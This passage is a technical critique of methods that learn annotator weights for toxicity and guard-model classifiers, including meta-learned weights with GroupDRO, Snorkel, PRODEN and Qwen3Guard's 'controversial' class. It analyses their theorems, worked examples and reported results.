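A little more weight on annotator j moves θ′ a little further in the direction −∇ℓ_j. By the chain rule, the effect on the clean loss is

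∂R(θ′)/∂v_j = −μ A_j, with A_j = ∇R(θ′) · ∇ℓ_j

A_j measures how well two directions agree: the direction that lowers the loss on annotator j's label and the direction that lowers the loss of the worst group. If A_j is positive, training on that label also helps the worst group. The weights have to add up to 1, so an annotator can gain only at the expense of others. Carrying the derivative through softmax gives the change in the annotator's score:

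change in a_j = α μ v_j (A_j − Ā)

where Ā is the weighted average of A over the text's annotators. The score rises if the annotator's label helps the worst group more than the average label on that text does. (In the full method, the weight network's parameters change instead of the scores themselves, so the update also affects the weights for similar texts.)

For a simple classifier that multiplies a text's features x by its parameters and converts the result into a probability q, A_j has three factors:

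A_j = (x · x_clean) × (q − y_j) × (q_clean − y_clean)

The first factor is the similarity between the training text and the clean text. The second and third are the classifier's errors measured against the annotator's label y_j and the clean label y_clean, where 1 means "toxic" and 0 means "not toxic". Suppose the worst group consists of toxic replies with polite warnings. The third factor is then negative. If an annotator votes "toxic" on a similar training text, the second factor is also negative, so A_j is positive. A "not toxic" vote makes the second factor positive and A_j negative. If the two texts have nothing in common, the first factor is zero and the vote's weight doesn't change. Ren and colleagues derive the same pattern for networks with many layers, where each layer has one product of similarities.

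### One round by hand

Suppose one annotator calls a training text toxic and two call it not toxic. All three annotators' scores start at 0, so each weight is 1/3 and the soft label is 0.333. The classifier has a single parameter, θ = 0, and the text's only feature is 1, so the classifier outputs 0.5. Both step sizes are 1. The only clean text has the same feature value and is toxic.

The gradient of the training loss is output minus target, or 0.5 − 0.333 = 0.167. The trial step therefore moves the parameter to −0.167, which lowers the classifier's output from 0.5 to 0.458. The output should have risen, because the clean text is toxic.

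The gradient of the clean loss at this point is 0.458 − 1 = −0.542. The gradient of the loss is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 on a "toxic" label and 0.5 on a "not toxic" label. This gives A = 0.271 for the first annotator and −0.271 for each of the other two, and the average of the three is −0.090. The first annotator's score rises by 1/3 × (0.271 + 0.090) = 0.120, and each of the others falls by 0.060. After softmax, the first annotator's weight is about 0.375 and the others have 0.313 each. Only the first annotator chose "toxic", so the soft label is also 0.375.

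The classifier step starts again from θ = 0 and moves the parameter to −(0.5 − 0.375) = −0.125. The loss on the clean text is now 0.758. With the old weights it would have been 0.780, so the weight step helped. But before the round began it was 0.693, so the classifier still got worse. Repeating the round gives these values:

| Rounds completed | Soft label | Classifier's parameter | Loss on the clean text |
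|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.758 |
| 2 | 0.421 | −0.173 | 0.783 |
| 3 | 0.471 | −0.159 | 0.776 |
| 4 | 0.521 | −0.098 | 0.743 |
| 5 | 0.569 | −0.005 | 0.695 |
| 6 | 0.612 | 0.108 | 0.640 |

The clean loss rises for the first two rounds because the soft label is below the classifier's output, so training lowers the output. In the third round, the soft label rises above the output and the loss begins to fall. If the rounds continue indefinitely, the soft label approaches 1 and the weights of the two annotators who said "not toxic" approach 0.

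### What the convergence theorems prove

Cheng and colleagues' first theorem is that the worst-group loss on the clean texts never rises from one round to the next. The loss rises twice in the example, so the example must break one of the theorem's assumptions.

The assumption it breaks concerns the alignment of two gradients. For some constant k, every round has to satisfy

∇R(θ′) · ∇L(θ; w_new) ≥ k ‖∇L(θ; w_new)‖²

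The theorem then allows any classifier step size μ up to 2k/L_R, where L_R is an upper bound on how fast the gradient of R can change, so a positive step size requires a positive k. In the first round of the example, the gradient of R is −0.542 and the gradient of the training loss is 0.125. Their product is negative, so no positive k satisfies the theorem's condition.

The condition requires the classifier's training step to point downhill on the worst-group loss as well. Once that is granted, the theorem takes only a few lines. For a smooth R, a step of size μ changes the worst-group loss by at most

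−μ ∇R · ∇L + (L_R μ² / 2) ‖∇L‖² ≤ −μ (k − L_R μ / 2) ‖∇L‖²

which is zero or less when μ ≤ 2k/L_R. The hard part is whether weighted labels from fallible annotators will produce a step that helps the worst group, and the theorem assumes that they do. The proof also needs the gradient of R at θ, whereas the assumption is about θ′. Stating the assumption at θ would fix this.

Ren and colleagues can prove what Cheng and colleagues assume, because their method gives zero weight to any training example that would raise the clean loss. If we treat the three votes in the example as training examples, their method drops both "not toxic" votes in the first round. The parameter moves to 0.5 and the clean loss falls to 0.474. Cheng and colleagues' method uses softmax weights, which are never zero, so misleading labels keep some influence and can outweigh the helpful ones for a while. Ren and colleagues'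 proof requires a small enough step size and the whole clean set in every round.

The theorem also assumes that R is smooth, meaning that its gradient never jumps. The gradient of a maximum over groups jumps wherever two groups tie for the highest loss. In the earlier example of replies that look alike, the worst-group loss falls with a slope of −2 until the output reaches 0.50, then rises with a slope of 2. The loss is also lowest at this tie. This is typical, because GroupDRO lowers the worst group's loss until another group's loss is just as high, so smoothness is likely to fail where training is supposed to end. Sagawa and colleagues prove convergence for their algorithm without this assumption, but only for convex losses, which rules out neural networks.

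Cheng and colleagues show in their second theorem that when α is proportional to 1/√T and μ is proportional to 1/T, the smallest expected squared gradient of R with respect to w over T rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. They interpret a gradient near zero as a sign that the weights are approaching a good solution.

The step sizes alone nearly guarantee this result. The weights affect R only through a classifier step of size μ, so the gradient is at most a constant times μ, as the proof states. Since μ is proportional to 1/T, the squared gradient is at most proportional to 1/T² in every round, whether or not the weights are good. Ignoring constants, the theorem's bound for 10,000 rounds is 0.01, while the step sizes alone give a bound of 0.00000001.

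The same bound limits how much the weight network can change. Each round changes w by at most α times the gradient, an amount proportional to 1/T^1.5, so T rounds change it by at most a multiple of 1/√T. Under the theorem's step sizes, a longer training run keeps the weights within a smaller distance of their starting values. The theorem does not apply to real training runs that use other step sizes.

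Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025) give a more informative theory of the same three updates in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, but their weights apply to training examples instead of annotators. They keep the product of the two step sizes constant, which prevents the weight updates from vanishing. For very wide networks, and data in which examples of the same class resemble each other, they prove that training has three phases. First, correctly labeled examples gain weight and mislabeled ones lose it. Then the mislabeled examples' weights stay at zero while the classifier learns the clean set. Once the loss on the clean set is close to zero, it provides almost no signal for adjusting the weights, and mislabeled examples can regain some weight. A test on images of two digits showed the same phases.

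Zhang, Holtz and colleagues also point out that convergence doesn't prevent a network from learning wrong labels. For toxicity classifiers, their results suggest checking accuracy on separate clean texts during training and stopping before the third phase harms the classifier. The separate texts are needed in any case, because both of Cheng and colleagues' theorems cover only the loss on the clean texts that guide the weights, not the loss on new texts.

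### What no weighting can repair

Cheng and colleagues assume that at least one annotator found the correct label. With only two classes, this is always true when the annotators disagree, so the assumption matters only for unanimous texts, where it means that the shared label is correct.

If all six annotators wrongly call a reply harmless, the soft label for "toxic" is 0 under any weights, because none of them voted "toxic". The weight step also leaves every score unchanged, because all six labels have the same gradient and so every A_j equals the average. Ren and colleagues' method can reduce the influence of the whole text, but this method can't, because the weights for each text always add up to 1.

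The method can correct an error that LLM annotators share only if some other annotators don't make it. If three LLMs flag a harmless comment because it contains "you" and three people do not, the weight network can learn to give the people's labels more weight on such comments. If all the annotators are LLMs and all of them flag it, the error goes straight into the soft label. A team that uses only LLM annotators to save money therefore loses this protection against shared errors.

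As with Wawa, the soft label is a weighted share of the votes, so agreement between reliable annotators does not count as additional evidence. The method sets the weights according to their effect on the classifier, so a soft label of 0.85 does not necessarily mean that 85% of such texts are toxic.

On the population reading, if 30% of the public would call a reply toxic, the right soft label is 0.30. But if the reply's clean label is "not toxic", the weight step gives more weight to annotators who said "not toxic" and pushes the soft label towards 0. The method treats an annotator who reliably represents the 30% as unreliable on such replies. A minority view gains weight only where it helps to predict the clean labels. In Cheng and colleagues' version of HateXplain, the clean label is the majority vote of the three human annotators, so an outvoted annotator is always counted as wrong.

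GroupDRO doesn't change this. Its groups are kinds of text, so it can protect replies about a rare topic but not the views of a small group of annotators.

The three updates would also work with soft clean labels. If a large, representative panel had judged the 1,000 clean texts, researchers could use the panel's vote shares as targets for R and form groups by topic alone. Annotators whose labels bring the classifier closer to the public's view would then get more weight. Cheng and colleagues did not try this, and it would require many more human votes per clean text.

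### Snorkel and PRODEN

Two of the methods that Cheng and colleagues compare with their own also replace equal votes with learned weights, but learn those weights without clean labels.

*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) combines labels from many imperfect sources, which can be annotators or short programs, such as one that checks whether the word "causes" appears between a chemical and a disease. Like Dawid-Skene, it treats the true label as hidden and estimates each source's accuracy from how the sources agree and disagree. It turns the votes into a probability for each text and then trains a classifier on these soft labels. The labels are fixed before the classifier is trained, so the classifier's mistakes cannot change them.

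Snorkel can misestimate sources' accuracy from their agreement if the sources are not independent. Ratner and colleagues give an extreme example with ten sources. Five always vote alike and are right 50% of the time, and the other five are independent and right 99% of the time. A model that assumes independence estimates that the first five are 100% accurate and the other five are 50% accurate. Clean labels would expose this mistake, because the five identical sources would match only about half of them.

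Cheng and colleagues see dependent annotators as a weakness of Snorkel. This is only partly fair, since Snorkel can also look for pairs of sources that vote alike and correct for them. A difference that remains is that Snorkel's basic model assigns each source one accuracy for all texts. *REALM* (2026) offers another way to work without clean labels, by learning each annotator's reliability while training a language model on the labels. It also aims to recover one correct answer.

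PRODEN, which Lv, Xu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning*, relies on the classifier's own judgement. Each training example comes with a set of candidate labels, exactly one of which is correct. All candidates start with equal weight. After that, the weight of candidate c is

weight of c = q_c / (sum of q over the candidates)

where q_c is the classifier's current probability for class c. As the classifier comes to prefer one candidate, that candidate gains weight, which strengthens the preference. This can work because networks tend to learn frequent patterns first, and the correct label should fit those patterns more often than any particular wrong one. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Investigating ECG Diagnosis with Ambiguous Labels using Partial Label Learning* (2025).

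PRODEN is poorly suited to classifying replies as "toxic" or "not toxic". Lv and colleagues define the problem for more than two classes and exclude candidate sets that contain every class. When annotators disagree about a reply, both classes are candidates, whether the vote was five to one or three to three. The classifier's probabilities for the two classes already add up to 1, so the formula returns them unchanged as the target. Output minus target is then zero, so after the first update the classifier learns nothing from replies that annotators disagreed on. In the worked example, the first update changes nothing either, because the equal starting weights match the classifier's output of 0.5.

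## What learned weights achieved on chatbot questions and responses

Cheng and colleagues tested their method on chatbot data from the security company Sec3. The data contains 6,941 user questions and 28,194 chatbot responses. Annotators sorted the questions into 15 classes, 14 for kinds of harm and one for everything else, and labelled the responses toxic or not toxic. Each text has six labels. Each task also has 1,000 texts with clean labels, which guide the weights, and about 2,000 more for testing.

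The three LLM annotators, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, were all released in 2023, so comparisons with them are out of date. Only three people provided the human labels, although Cheng and colleagues call the labels crowdsourced. One company recruited these annotators and taught them its definitions, so their votes are poor evidence of how the public would judge a response.

The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent. It includes the same comparison on HateXplain.

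| Training method | Responses | Questions | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous texts only | 79.7 / 61.3 | 30.6 / 12.9 | 70.0 / 63.6 |
| Majority vote | 79.2 / 59.6 | 73.8 / 66.6 | 71.4 / 65.0 |
| Votes weighted by annotator quality | 80.1 / 64.0 | 73.9 / 65.8 | 71.1 / 65.5 |
| Snorkel | 80.5 / 64.9 | 68.7 / 47.5 | 75.1 / 69.8 |
| One classifier per annotator | 81.1 / 57.9 | 70.7 / 56.6 | 77.2 / 69.8 |
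| PRODEN | 36.1 / 9.9 | 23.1 / 8.9 | 38.4 / 28.6 |
| Average-label learning | 35.9 / 9.3 | 19.4 / 12.4 | 61.6 / 50.3 |
| Vote shares | 85.5 / 62.6 | 74.8 / 67.7 | 74.3 / 68.8 |
| Learned weights | 89.8 / 77.8 | 78.4 / 69.4 | 79.2 / 72.5 |

### Results on responses

Learned weights did best on every measure, and their lead was largest on responses. Compared with vote shares, they cut the average error rate from 14.5% to 10.2% and the error rate in the worst group from 37.4% to 22.2%.

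Vote shares had already gained six points on average over the majority vote. On HateXplain, Muhumuza and colleagues found no such gain. One possible reason for the difference is that the six annotators of the chatbot data can split three to three. A majority label must then favor one side, while a vote share records the tie as 0.50. For the worst group, vote shares led by only three points, and their accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points across three training runs.

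Those standard deviations reflect only differences between training runs, because every run used the same test texts. If 2,000 test responses are split into 15 equal groups, each group has about 133, and an accuracy of 78% has a margin of error of about 7 points. The 15-point gain in the worst group on responses is still probably real, but the 1.8-point gain in the worst group on questions could easily be due to chance.

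PRODEN and average-label learning, which gives equal weight to every label that at least one annotator chose, both failed completely. On responses, always predicting the more common label would have scored about 64%. With two classes, PRODEN learns nothing from texts that annotators disagree on, but it should still learn from unanimous ones, and training on those alone gave 79.7%. Annotator disagreement therefore doesn't explain PRODEN's failure, which may be due to a fault in the code or the settings, so outperforming PRODEN is only weak evidence that another method works well.

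Training with learned weights is practical, though it takes about twice as long as training with vote shares. On the responses, it took 10.4 hours on one A100 graphics processor, compared with 5.2 hours for vote shares. On the questions, the times were 0.74 and 0.34 hours. Training one classifier per annotator took even longer, at 19.3 hours for the responses. After training, only the classifier has to run, so learned weights add no computation to screening a response.

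### Questions that fit several classes

On questions, learned weights were 3.6 points more accurate than vote shares on average. Annotators agreed much less often on questions than on responses. Training only on unanimous texts took 75% as long as training on all majority labels for responses, but only 9% as long for questions. If training time is proportional to the number of texts, all six annotators agreed on about three quarters of responses and a tenth of questions. That would leave roughly 630 questions to train on for 15 classes, which would explain the accuracy of 30.6%.

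Some of this disagreement may come from allowing only one class per question, rather than from error or differences of opinion. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that many of the questions fit several classes at once. For example, it counts a question from a user who hates a neighbour and wants to harm him without getting caught as violent content, physical harm and deception. Annotators who may choose only one class can disagree about such a question even if they understand it in the same way.

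A test that accepts only one class per question also understates accuracy. If 30% of questions fit two classes equally well and the clean label names one of the two at random, a perfect classifier would score only 85%. The 78.4% for learned weights may be closer to the achievable maximum than it appears.

The study by Kou and colleagues is the closest to a follow-up of the original experiments, and the two papers share an author. It compares twelve training methods, including SLDRO, which represents the method of Cheng and colleagues. Kou and colleagues had ten annotators mark every class that applied to each validation and test text, and kept the classes that a majority chose. The score is mean average precision, which is 1 if, for every class, the classifier ranks all the texts that belong to the class above all the others.

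| Training method | Questions | Responses | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SLDRO | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Kou and colleagues' own method | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

These figures are for classifiers based on RoBERTa, where SLDRO came second on all three datasets. With two other language models, it also beat the majority vote every time, twice only narrowly, but sometimes came fourth. Each figure comes from a single run.

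However, the study does not replicate learned weights, because each training text has only one label, from one annotator. That label's weight is always 1, so there are no weights to learn. Kou and colleagues describe SLDRO as training on averaged annotator scores, which sounds more like vote shares than learned weights. No independent team seems to have repeated the original experiment.

Kou and colleagues recruited 16 annotators, all men from one country with some training in machine learning, and play down this lack of diversity on the grounds that the task is objective. That may be reasonable for recognising a request for malware, but it is much less reasonable for hateful content, where annotators' attitudes affect their labels.

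### What the HateXplain result can show

On HateXplain, Cheng and colleagues used three people's votes as training labels and the majority of those same votes as the clean labels. A high score therefore means only that the classifier has learned to predict the majority vote.

This makes the size of the gain puzzling. If no other labels were used in training, the majority labels were all correct, so better weights could not have corrected any. Yet the classifier with learned weights was 7.8 points more accurate than the one trained on majority labels. Softer targets may have helped it generalise, but vote shares are soft too, and training on them added only 2.9 points. The clean labels add no new judgements here either, although GroupDRO may still have improved training.

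The accuracies are also not comparable with the 69% that Muhumuza and colleagues reported for three classes, because the posts here probably had only two possible labels. Telling toxic posts from normal ones is easier than also separating hate speech from merely offensive language. PRODEN scored 38.37% and average-label learning 61.63%, neither with any variation across runs. These figures add up to exactly 100%, probably because one classifier gave every post the first label and the other gave every post the second.

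### People only and LLMs only

Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with labels from the three people alone and from the three LLMs alone. Learned weights again beat every other method on both tasks. LLM labels generally produced better classifiers than human labels for questions, but human labels were better for responses.

The prompts are a likely reason for the difference. The prompt for questions listed all 15 classes, so the LLMs had much the same scheme as the human annotators, while the prompt for responses didn't define "toxic". A better prompt might have removed much of the difference, but the two tasks also differ in other ways, so this is a guess.

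On responses, the other methods were much more accurate with three people than with all six annotators, so the three LLMs' poor labels made their training data worse. Learned weights became more accurate with all six. This is the best evidence that the weights work as intended, since a method that can discount a bad annotator should lose little accuracy when one is added.

The lead of learned weights on responses comes from the main comparison, which uses all six annotators, and the simpler methods do badly in that setting. A team could have checked its LLM annotators against the 1,000 clean labels, dropped the bad ones, and then used an ordinary majority vote or vote share, so the fair comparison is between learned weights and that simpler procedure.

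The finished classifier was about as accurate as GPT-4 Turbo on questions and more accurate than any of the human annotators. On responses, it was much more accurate than all six annotators. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were much better annotators than Claude 2. With newer LLMs and a prompt that defines toxicity, annotators might differ less in quality, which would leave less for the weights to correct.

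### How much the clean labels contribute

In the main table, only learned weights are trained using the 1,000 clean labels. They therefore have two advantages over the other methods, better information and a more sophisticated way of combining votes. Cheng and colleagues ran two further experiments that help separate the effects of these advantages.

In one, they trained a classifier on only the clean labels, using GroupDRO. In the other, they kept the learned weights but replaced GroupDRO with CVaR, a loss that focuses training on the texts with the highest losses and can be used without knowing which group each text belongs to.

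| Training method | Uses clean labels | Responses | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote shares | No | 85.5 / 62.6 | 74.8 / 67.7 |
| Clean labels alone, GroupDRO | Yes | 85.0 / 67.1 | 65.3 / 54.1 |
| Learned weights, CVaR | Yes | 86.7 / 68.3 | 75.8 / 66.7 |
| Learned weights, GroupDRO | Yes | 89.8 / 77.8 | 78.4 / 69.4 |

On responses, 1,000 clean labels gave nearly the same average accuracy as six labels on each of 28,194 texts (roughly 169,000 labels), and a better result for the worst group. A team with a limited budget might reasonably check a few labels carefully before buying many more unchecked ones.

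The results for questions support the opposite choice. With 15 classes, 1,000 clean labels provide about 67 per class, and the classifier trained on them was almost ten points less accurate on average than the one trained on vote shares. A large set of imperfect labels is valuable when there are many classes to learn.

Combining the two sources beats either one alone on both tasks, but there are simpler ways to combine them. A team could train on vote shares first and then on the clean texts, or just add the clean texts to the training data. In *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, Nanda, Uesato and Gowal compared strategies for training a toxicity classifier on a small set of human labels and a large set of artificial labels that were biased against identity groups. Cheng and colleagues report no comparison with these simpler methods, so some of the 4.3-point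 gain over vote shares on responses may come from having clean labels rather than from the learned weights.

The CVaR results suggest that the groups matter more than the learned weights alone. With CVaR, which uses no group information, learned weights beat vote shares on responses by only 1.2 points on average and 5.7 points in the worst group. GroupDRO added another 3.1 and 9.5 points, respectively. But CVaR may do worse than an ordinary average loss on the clean texts, because it focuses on the hardest texts, which in a small clean set are often mislabelled or ambiguous. Testing learned weights with an average loss on the clean texts would show how much of the gain depends on GroupDRO.

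GroupDRO brought only small gains without clean labels. Cheng and colleagues also added it to four of the simpler methods, including the majority vote and Snorkel. On responses, average accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points and worst-group accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points. These methods presumably had to form the groups from labels inferred from the votes. A toxic response that the annotators had wrongly called harmless would then be grouped with the harmless responses, and GroupDRO would train the classifier to repeat the mistake.

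### Refusals as a spurious cue

The groups are supposed to stop the classifier from relying on phrases such as "I cannot", which 82% of the non-toxic responses contain. These responses are mostly refusals of harmful requests, in which the chatbot usually apologises and says it cannot help.

How much a classifier gains from relying on the cue also depends on how often toxic responses contain it. Suppose 10% of them do and both classes are equally common. A rule that labels a response harmless if it contains "I cannot" and toxic otherwise would correctly classify 82% of the harmless responses and 90% of the toxic ones, for an accuracy of 86%. That is as good as the average accuracy with vote shares, though the rule checks only for one phrase.

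In most responses the phrase is a good reason for the label, because a chatbot that refuses has not given the harmful information. The phrase is misleading when the chatbot expresses regret and then answers anyway, or when it adds a warning to instructions, as in the dark web reply. A classifier should therefore detect whether the chatbot actually refuses.

To see what their classifier relies on, Cheng and colleagues removed one part of a response at a time and measured how much the classifier's output changed. In the dark web reply, the sentence about reaching the dark web through Tor mattered most, and polite phrases had little influence. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one example. Researchers could run a stronger test, similar to Yue and Vance's pronoun edits, by adding an apology to a few hundred toxic responses, removing one from a few hundred harmless responses, and counting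 how many labels change. Repeating the test on a classifier trained with vote shares would show how much the learned weights helped.

The data may also contain cues that mark a response as toxic. The dark web reply begins with a tag that labels it as coming from a jailbroken chatbot, one that a user has tricked into ignoring its safety rules. The most common words in the response topics include "dan" and "jailer", which look like traces of jailbreak prompts. If such tags usually accompany toxic responses, a classifier can learn to rely on them. It would then score well on test responses from the same source but worse on harmful responses without a tag, which a guard model most needs to catch.

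### Topics instead of groups of people

Each group in "worst group" combines one of the 15 automatically found topics with a label, so the term doesn't refer to a disadvantaged group of people. The topics are rough. "Gambling" and "neighbor" are each among the top ten words of two response topics, and only one topic clearly seems to collect refusals.

None of the response topics has a word for an ethnic, religious or sexual identity among its top ten words, though one question topic has "gay", "white" and "man". Higher worst-group accuracy on responses is therefore not evidence that the classifier treats responses about different communities equally well.

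The reported figures also may not use groups that separate toxic from harmless texts. If they did, a classifier that gives every post the same label would get every post in some groups wrong, so its worst-group accuracy should be zero. On HateXplain, the two classifiers that apparently gave every post the same label had worst-group accuracies of 28.6% and 50.3%, so the groups used for scoring must have contained posts with both labels. These groups were probably the topics alone, even though GroupDRO used both topics and labels during training.

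This makes the test less demanding. On responses, average-label learning also seems to have given every text the same label, and its accuracy on the worst topic was 9.25%. If so, about 91% of the responses in that topic must have had the other label. If the topic contained 133 test responses, about 12 had the rarer label. A classifier that got all 12 wrong and the rest right would be 91% accurate on the topic, well above the 77.8% that Cheng and colleagues report for the worst group. If the rare label in a topic full of refusals is "toxic", the 12 errors would be toxic responses that look like refusals, which GroupDRO is meant to prevent. Measuring accuracy by both topic and label would reveal these errors.

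### GroupDRO on comments that mention identities

In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Mokshit Surana tested whether GroupDRO helps with texts about particular communities, using 200,000 Civil Comments with majority labels instead of learned weights. Surana grouped the comments by the identity they mention and by their label, then compared GroupDRO with ordinary training and with a simpler method that gives more weight to comments in rare groups.

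The table shows results for comments that mention White people, which were among the hardest to classify. The first two rows show how often the classifier ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one. The calibration errors are expected calibration errors, and those for comments that mention White people are sums of two figures that Surana reports.

| Measure | Ordinary training | More weight on rare groups | GroupDRO |
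|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comment without an identity ranks above harmless comment about White people | 78.0% | 88.4% | 86.6% |
| Toxic comment about White people ranks above harmless comment without an identity | 94.8% | 83.0% | 85.5% |
| Calibration error, comments without an identity | 1.0% | 2.5% | 11.8% |
| Calibration error, comments about White people | 8.7% | 25.7% | 13.5% |
| Harmless comments about White people with a score above 0.9 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |

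For all eight identities that Surana tested, GroupDRO reduced the tendency to rank harmless comments about an identity as more toxic than toxic comments about something else. But the classifiers also more often ranked toxic comments about an identity below harmless comments without one. They became no better at telling toxic from harmless comments about the same identity, because GroupDRO had mostly lowered the toxicity scores of all these comments relative to the others.

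At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the improvement nearly disappeared. With ordinary training, the error rate on comments about White people was 19.9 points higher than on comments that mentioned no identity, and with GroupDRO it was 20.5 points higher. GroupDRO narrowed the gap from 9.3 to 7.0 points for comments about Muslims and from 16.5 to 13.7 points for comments about gay and lesbian people.

GroupDRO made calibration more equal but worse. Ordinary training gave well-calibrated scores for comments without an identity and much poorer ones for the rest. GroupDRO removed this difference mainly by worsening the scores that had been well calibrated. It also raised the calibration error for seven of the eight identities. This fits the earlier calculation, in which grouping by label pushed outputs towards 0.50. Only 8% of these comments are toxic, so a push towards 0.50 usually makes the score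 too high. Temperature scaling could not correct the scores because it cannot lower them all.

A push towards 0.50 does not explain the harmless comments with very high scores. The comment "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks" counts as harmless, but its score rose from 0.68 with ordinary training to 0.98 with GroupDRO. Judging from the percentages, about 17 harmless comments about White people scored above 0.9 with GroupDRO, compared with one with ordinary training. These numbers are small, but a site that automatically removes everything above 0.9 would delete such comments.

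Surana also tested abstention, in which the classifier leaves the comments it is least sure about to people. With ordinary training, the error rate fell from 5.4% on all comments to 0.75% when the classifier skipped the least certain 30%. With GroupDRO, the error rate on the remaining comments rose as the classifier skipped more of them, so its confidence was useless for choosing which comments to send to a human reviewer. For comments about White people, none of the three methods brought the error rate below 14%, however many comments the classifier skipped, because it was confident in its wrong verdicts.

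The study has very few test comments for some identities, such as 83 for Jewish people, and all its classifiers are versions of DistilBERT, a small language model. Comments without an identity held most of GroupDRO's weight, so a different grouping or step size might have worked better. The calibration figures are also not fully consistent. Surana reports an overall calibration error of 13.4% for GroupDRO, but an overall error calculated in the same way cannot exceed the weighted average of the group errors, which is about 12%.

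These problems may be milder with learned weights. Surana trained the classifier itself with GroupDRO, whereas Cheng and colleagues use GroupDRO only to choose the annotators' weights. Those weights cannot change the soft label of a response on which all six annotators agree, so GroupDRO cannot pull that label towards 0.50. But GroupDRO can distort the labels of contested responses, which are the ones a human reviewer would most want to see. Cheng and colleagues report only accuracy, so it is unknown whether their classifier is less confident about the responses it gets wrong.

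## Guard models that use written rules and a middle category

Learned weights, like the other methods so far, are designed to use existing disagreement between annotators. Large social media companies usually try to prevent disagreement by writing rules for what counts as toxic and telling annotators to apply them. If two annotators still disagree, one of them has misapplied the rules or the rules have a gap, and the company can fix either problem.

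In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger and colleagues call this prescriptive annotation and contrast it with descriptive annotation, which surveys people's own views. They consider both legitimate but object when dataset creators choose neither, because the labels then show neither what people believe nor how one rule applies.

They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts. They randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every annotator labelled each post as hateful or not.

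| What annotators had to judge | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether they personally felt the post was hateful | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post met the criteria for hate speech | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Whether the post met the criteria for hate speech | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines cut the rate at which two annotators disagreed from 26% to 6%, while a short definition made no difference. High agreement shows that people can apply a rule, but not that the rule is a good one. Annotators would probably agree even more if they were told to label every post with a swearword as hateful.

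Guidelines also never cover every case. Facebook's guidelines were 300 pages long by 2021, and *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) points out that experts may disagree about hate speech even in criminal law.

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard model that takes a written policy as input along with the text to classify, so a platform can change its policy without training a new model. The paper describes moderation policies as "black and white codes" that leave reviewers as little room for personal judgement as possible. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two larger models that work in a similar way.

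Applying rules is still hard for such models. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a test in which a model had to apply several policies to each text and scored only if it got all of them right. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model and 43.2% for GPT-5. These figures understate how well the models apply a single policy. A model that applies each of seven policies correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all seven right for only 48% of texts.

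### How Qwen3Guard got its labels

Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents guard models that combine a written policy with a third class between "safe" and "unsafe". The policy lists eight kinds of harm, such as violence and copyright violation, plus a jailbreak category that applies only to prompts. The third class, "controversial", covers texts whose harmfulness depends on the context or might be judged differently in different applications.

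The training data contains 1.19 million prompts and responses, some from people and some from LLMs. The team paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", to keep the model from treating the word "make" as a sign of danger. Several Qwen models then labelled the unlabelled texts, and the team combined their votes, using a small set of human labels as a reference. The combined safety labels had an F1 above 0.9 on human-labelled texts. But the LLM annotators are all Qwen models, so voting may not remove errors they share.

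Few texts were labelled "controversial", so the team built more examples:

1. It split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. On A, it trained one model with extra safe texts and another with extra unsafe texts.
3. Both models labelled B, and any text on which they conflicted became "controversial".
4. The team swapped the halves and repeated the procedure to label A.

The team then used another model, Qwen3-32B, to correct some of the remaining errors. It contradicts itself about which of the two models is stricter. It first writes that doubling the safe texts makes a model more permissive, as expected, but later describes the model with extra safe texts as the strict one. This doesn't affect the "controversial" labels, which depend only on whether the two models' outputs differ.

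### What "controversial" leaves out

A simplified calculation shows how this class relates to a soft label. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts gives a reply a probability p of being unsafe. Doubling the safe texts in training roughly halves the odds of "unsafe", and doubling the unsafe texts roughly doubles them. The model with extra safe texts will then call the reply unsafe only if p is above 2/3, and the model with extra unsafe texts will do so if p is above 1/3, so they disagree when p is between 1/3 and 2/3. The team tuned the real proportions on validation data, so the real boundaries may be different.

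"Controversial" therefore corresponds roughly to the middle range of a soft label. Replies at 0.35 and 0.65 both fall in this class, although most people might accept the first and reject the second.

The underlying probability also comes from classifiers, not from a crowd. A text can fall in the middle category because people disagree about it, because the policy does not cover it, or because the training data contains few texts like it. The category also doesn't show who would object. "Controversial" would be a fair label for the lynching reply in DICES but would hide the gap between Black and White annotators.

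### Strict mode and loose mode

An operator chooses whether to treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The table shows the F1 score of the largest Qwen3Guard model on some of the English prompt tests.

| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
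| Average of all seven sets | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The better mode depends on the policy behind the test labels, and the wrong choice can lower F1 by 15 points. For responses, the choice changed F1 by less than two points on six of seven test sets. The Qwen Team suggests that policies differ more for prompts because some developers let borderline prompts through and trust the chatbot to answer them safely, while others block them before they reach the chatbot.

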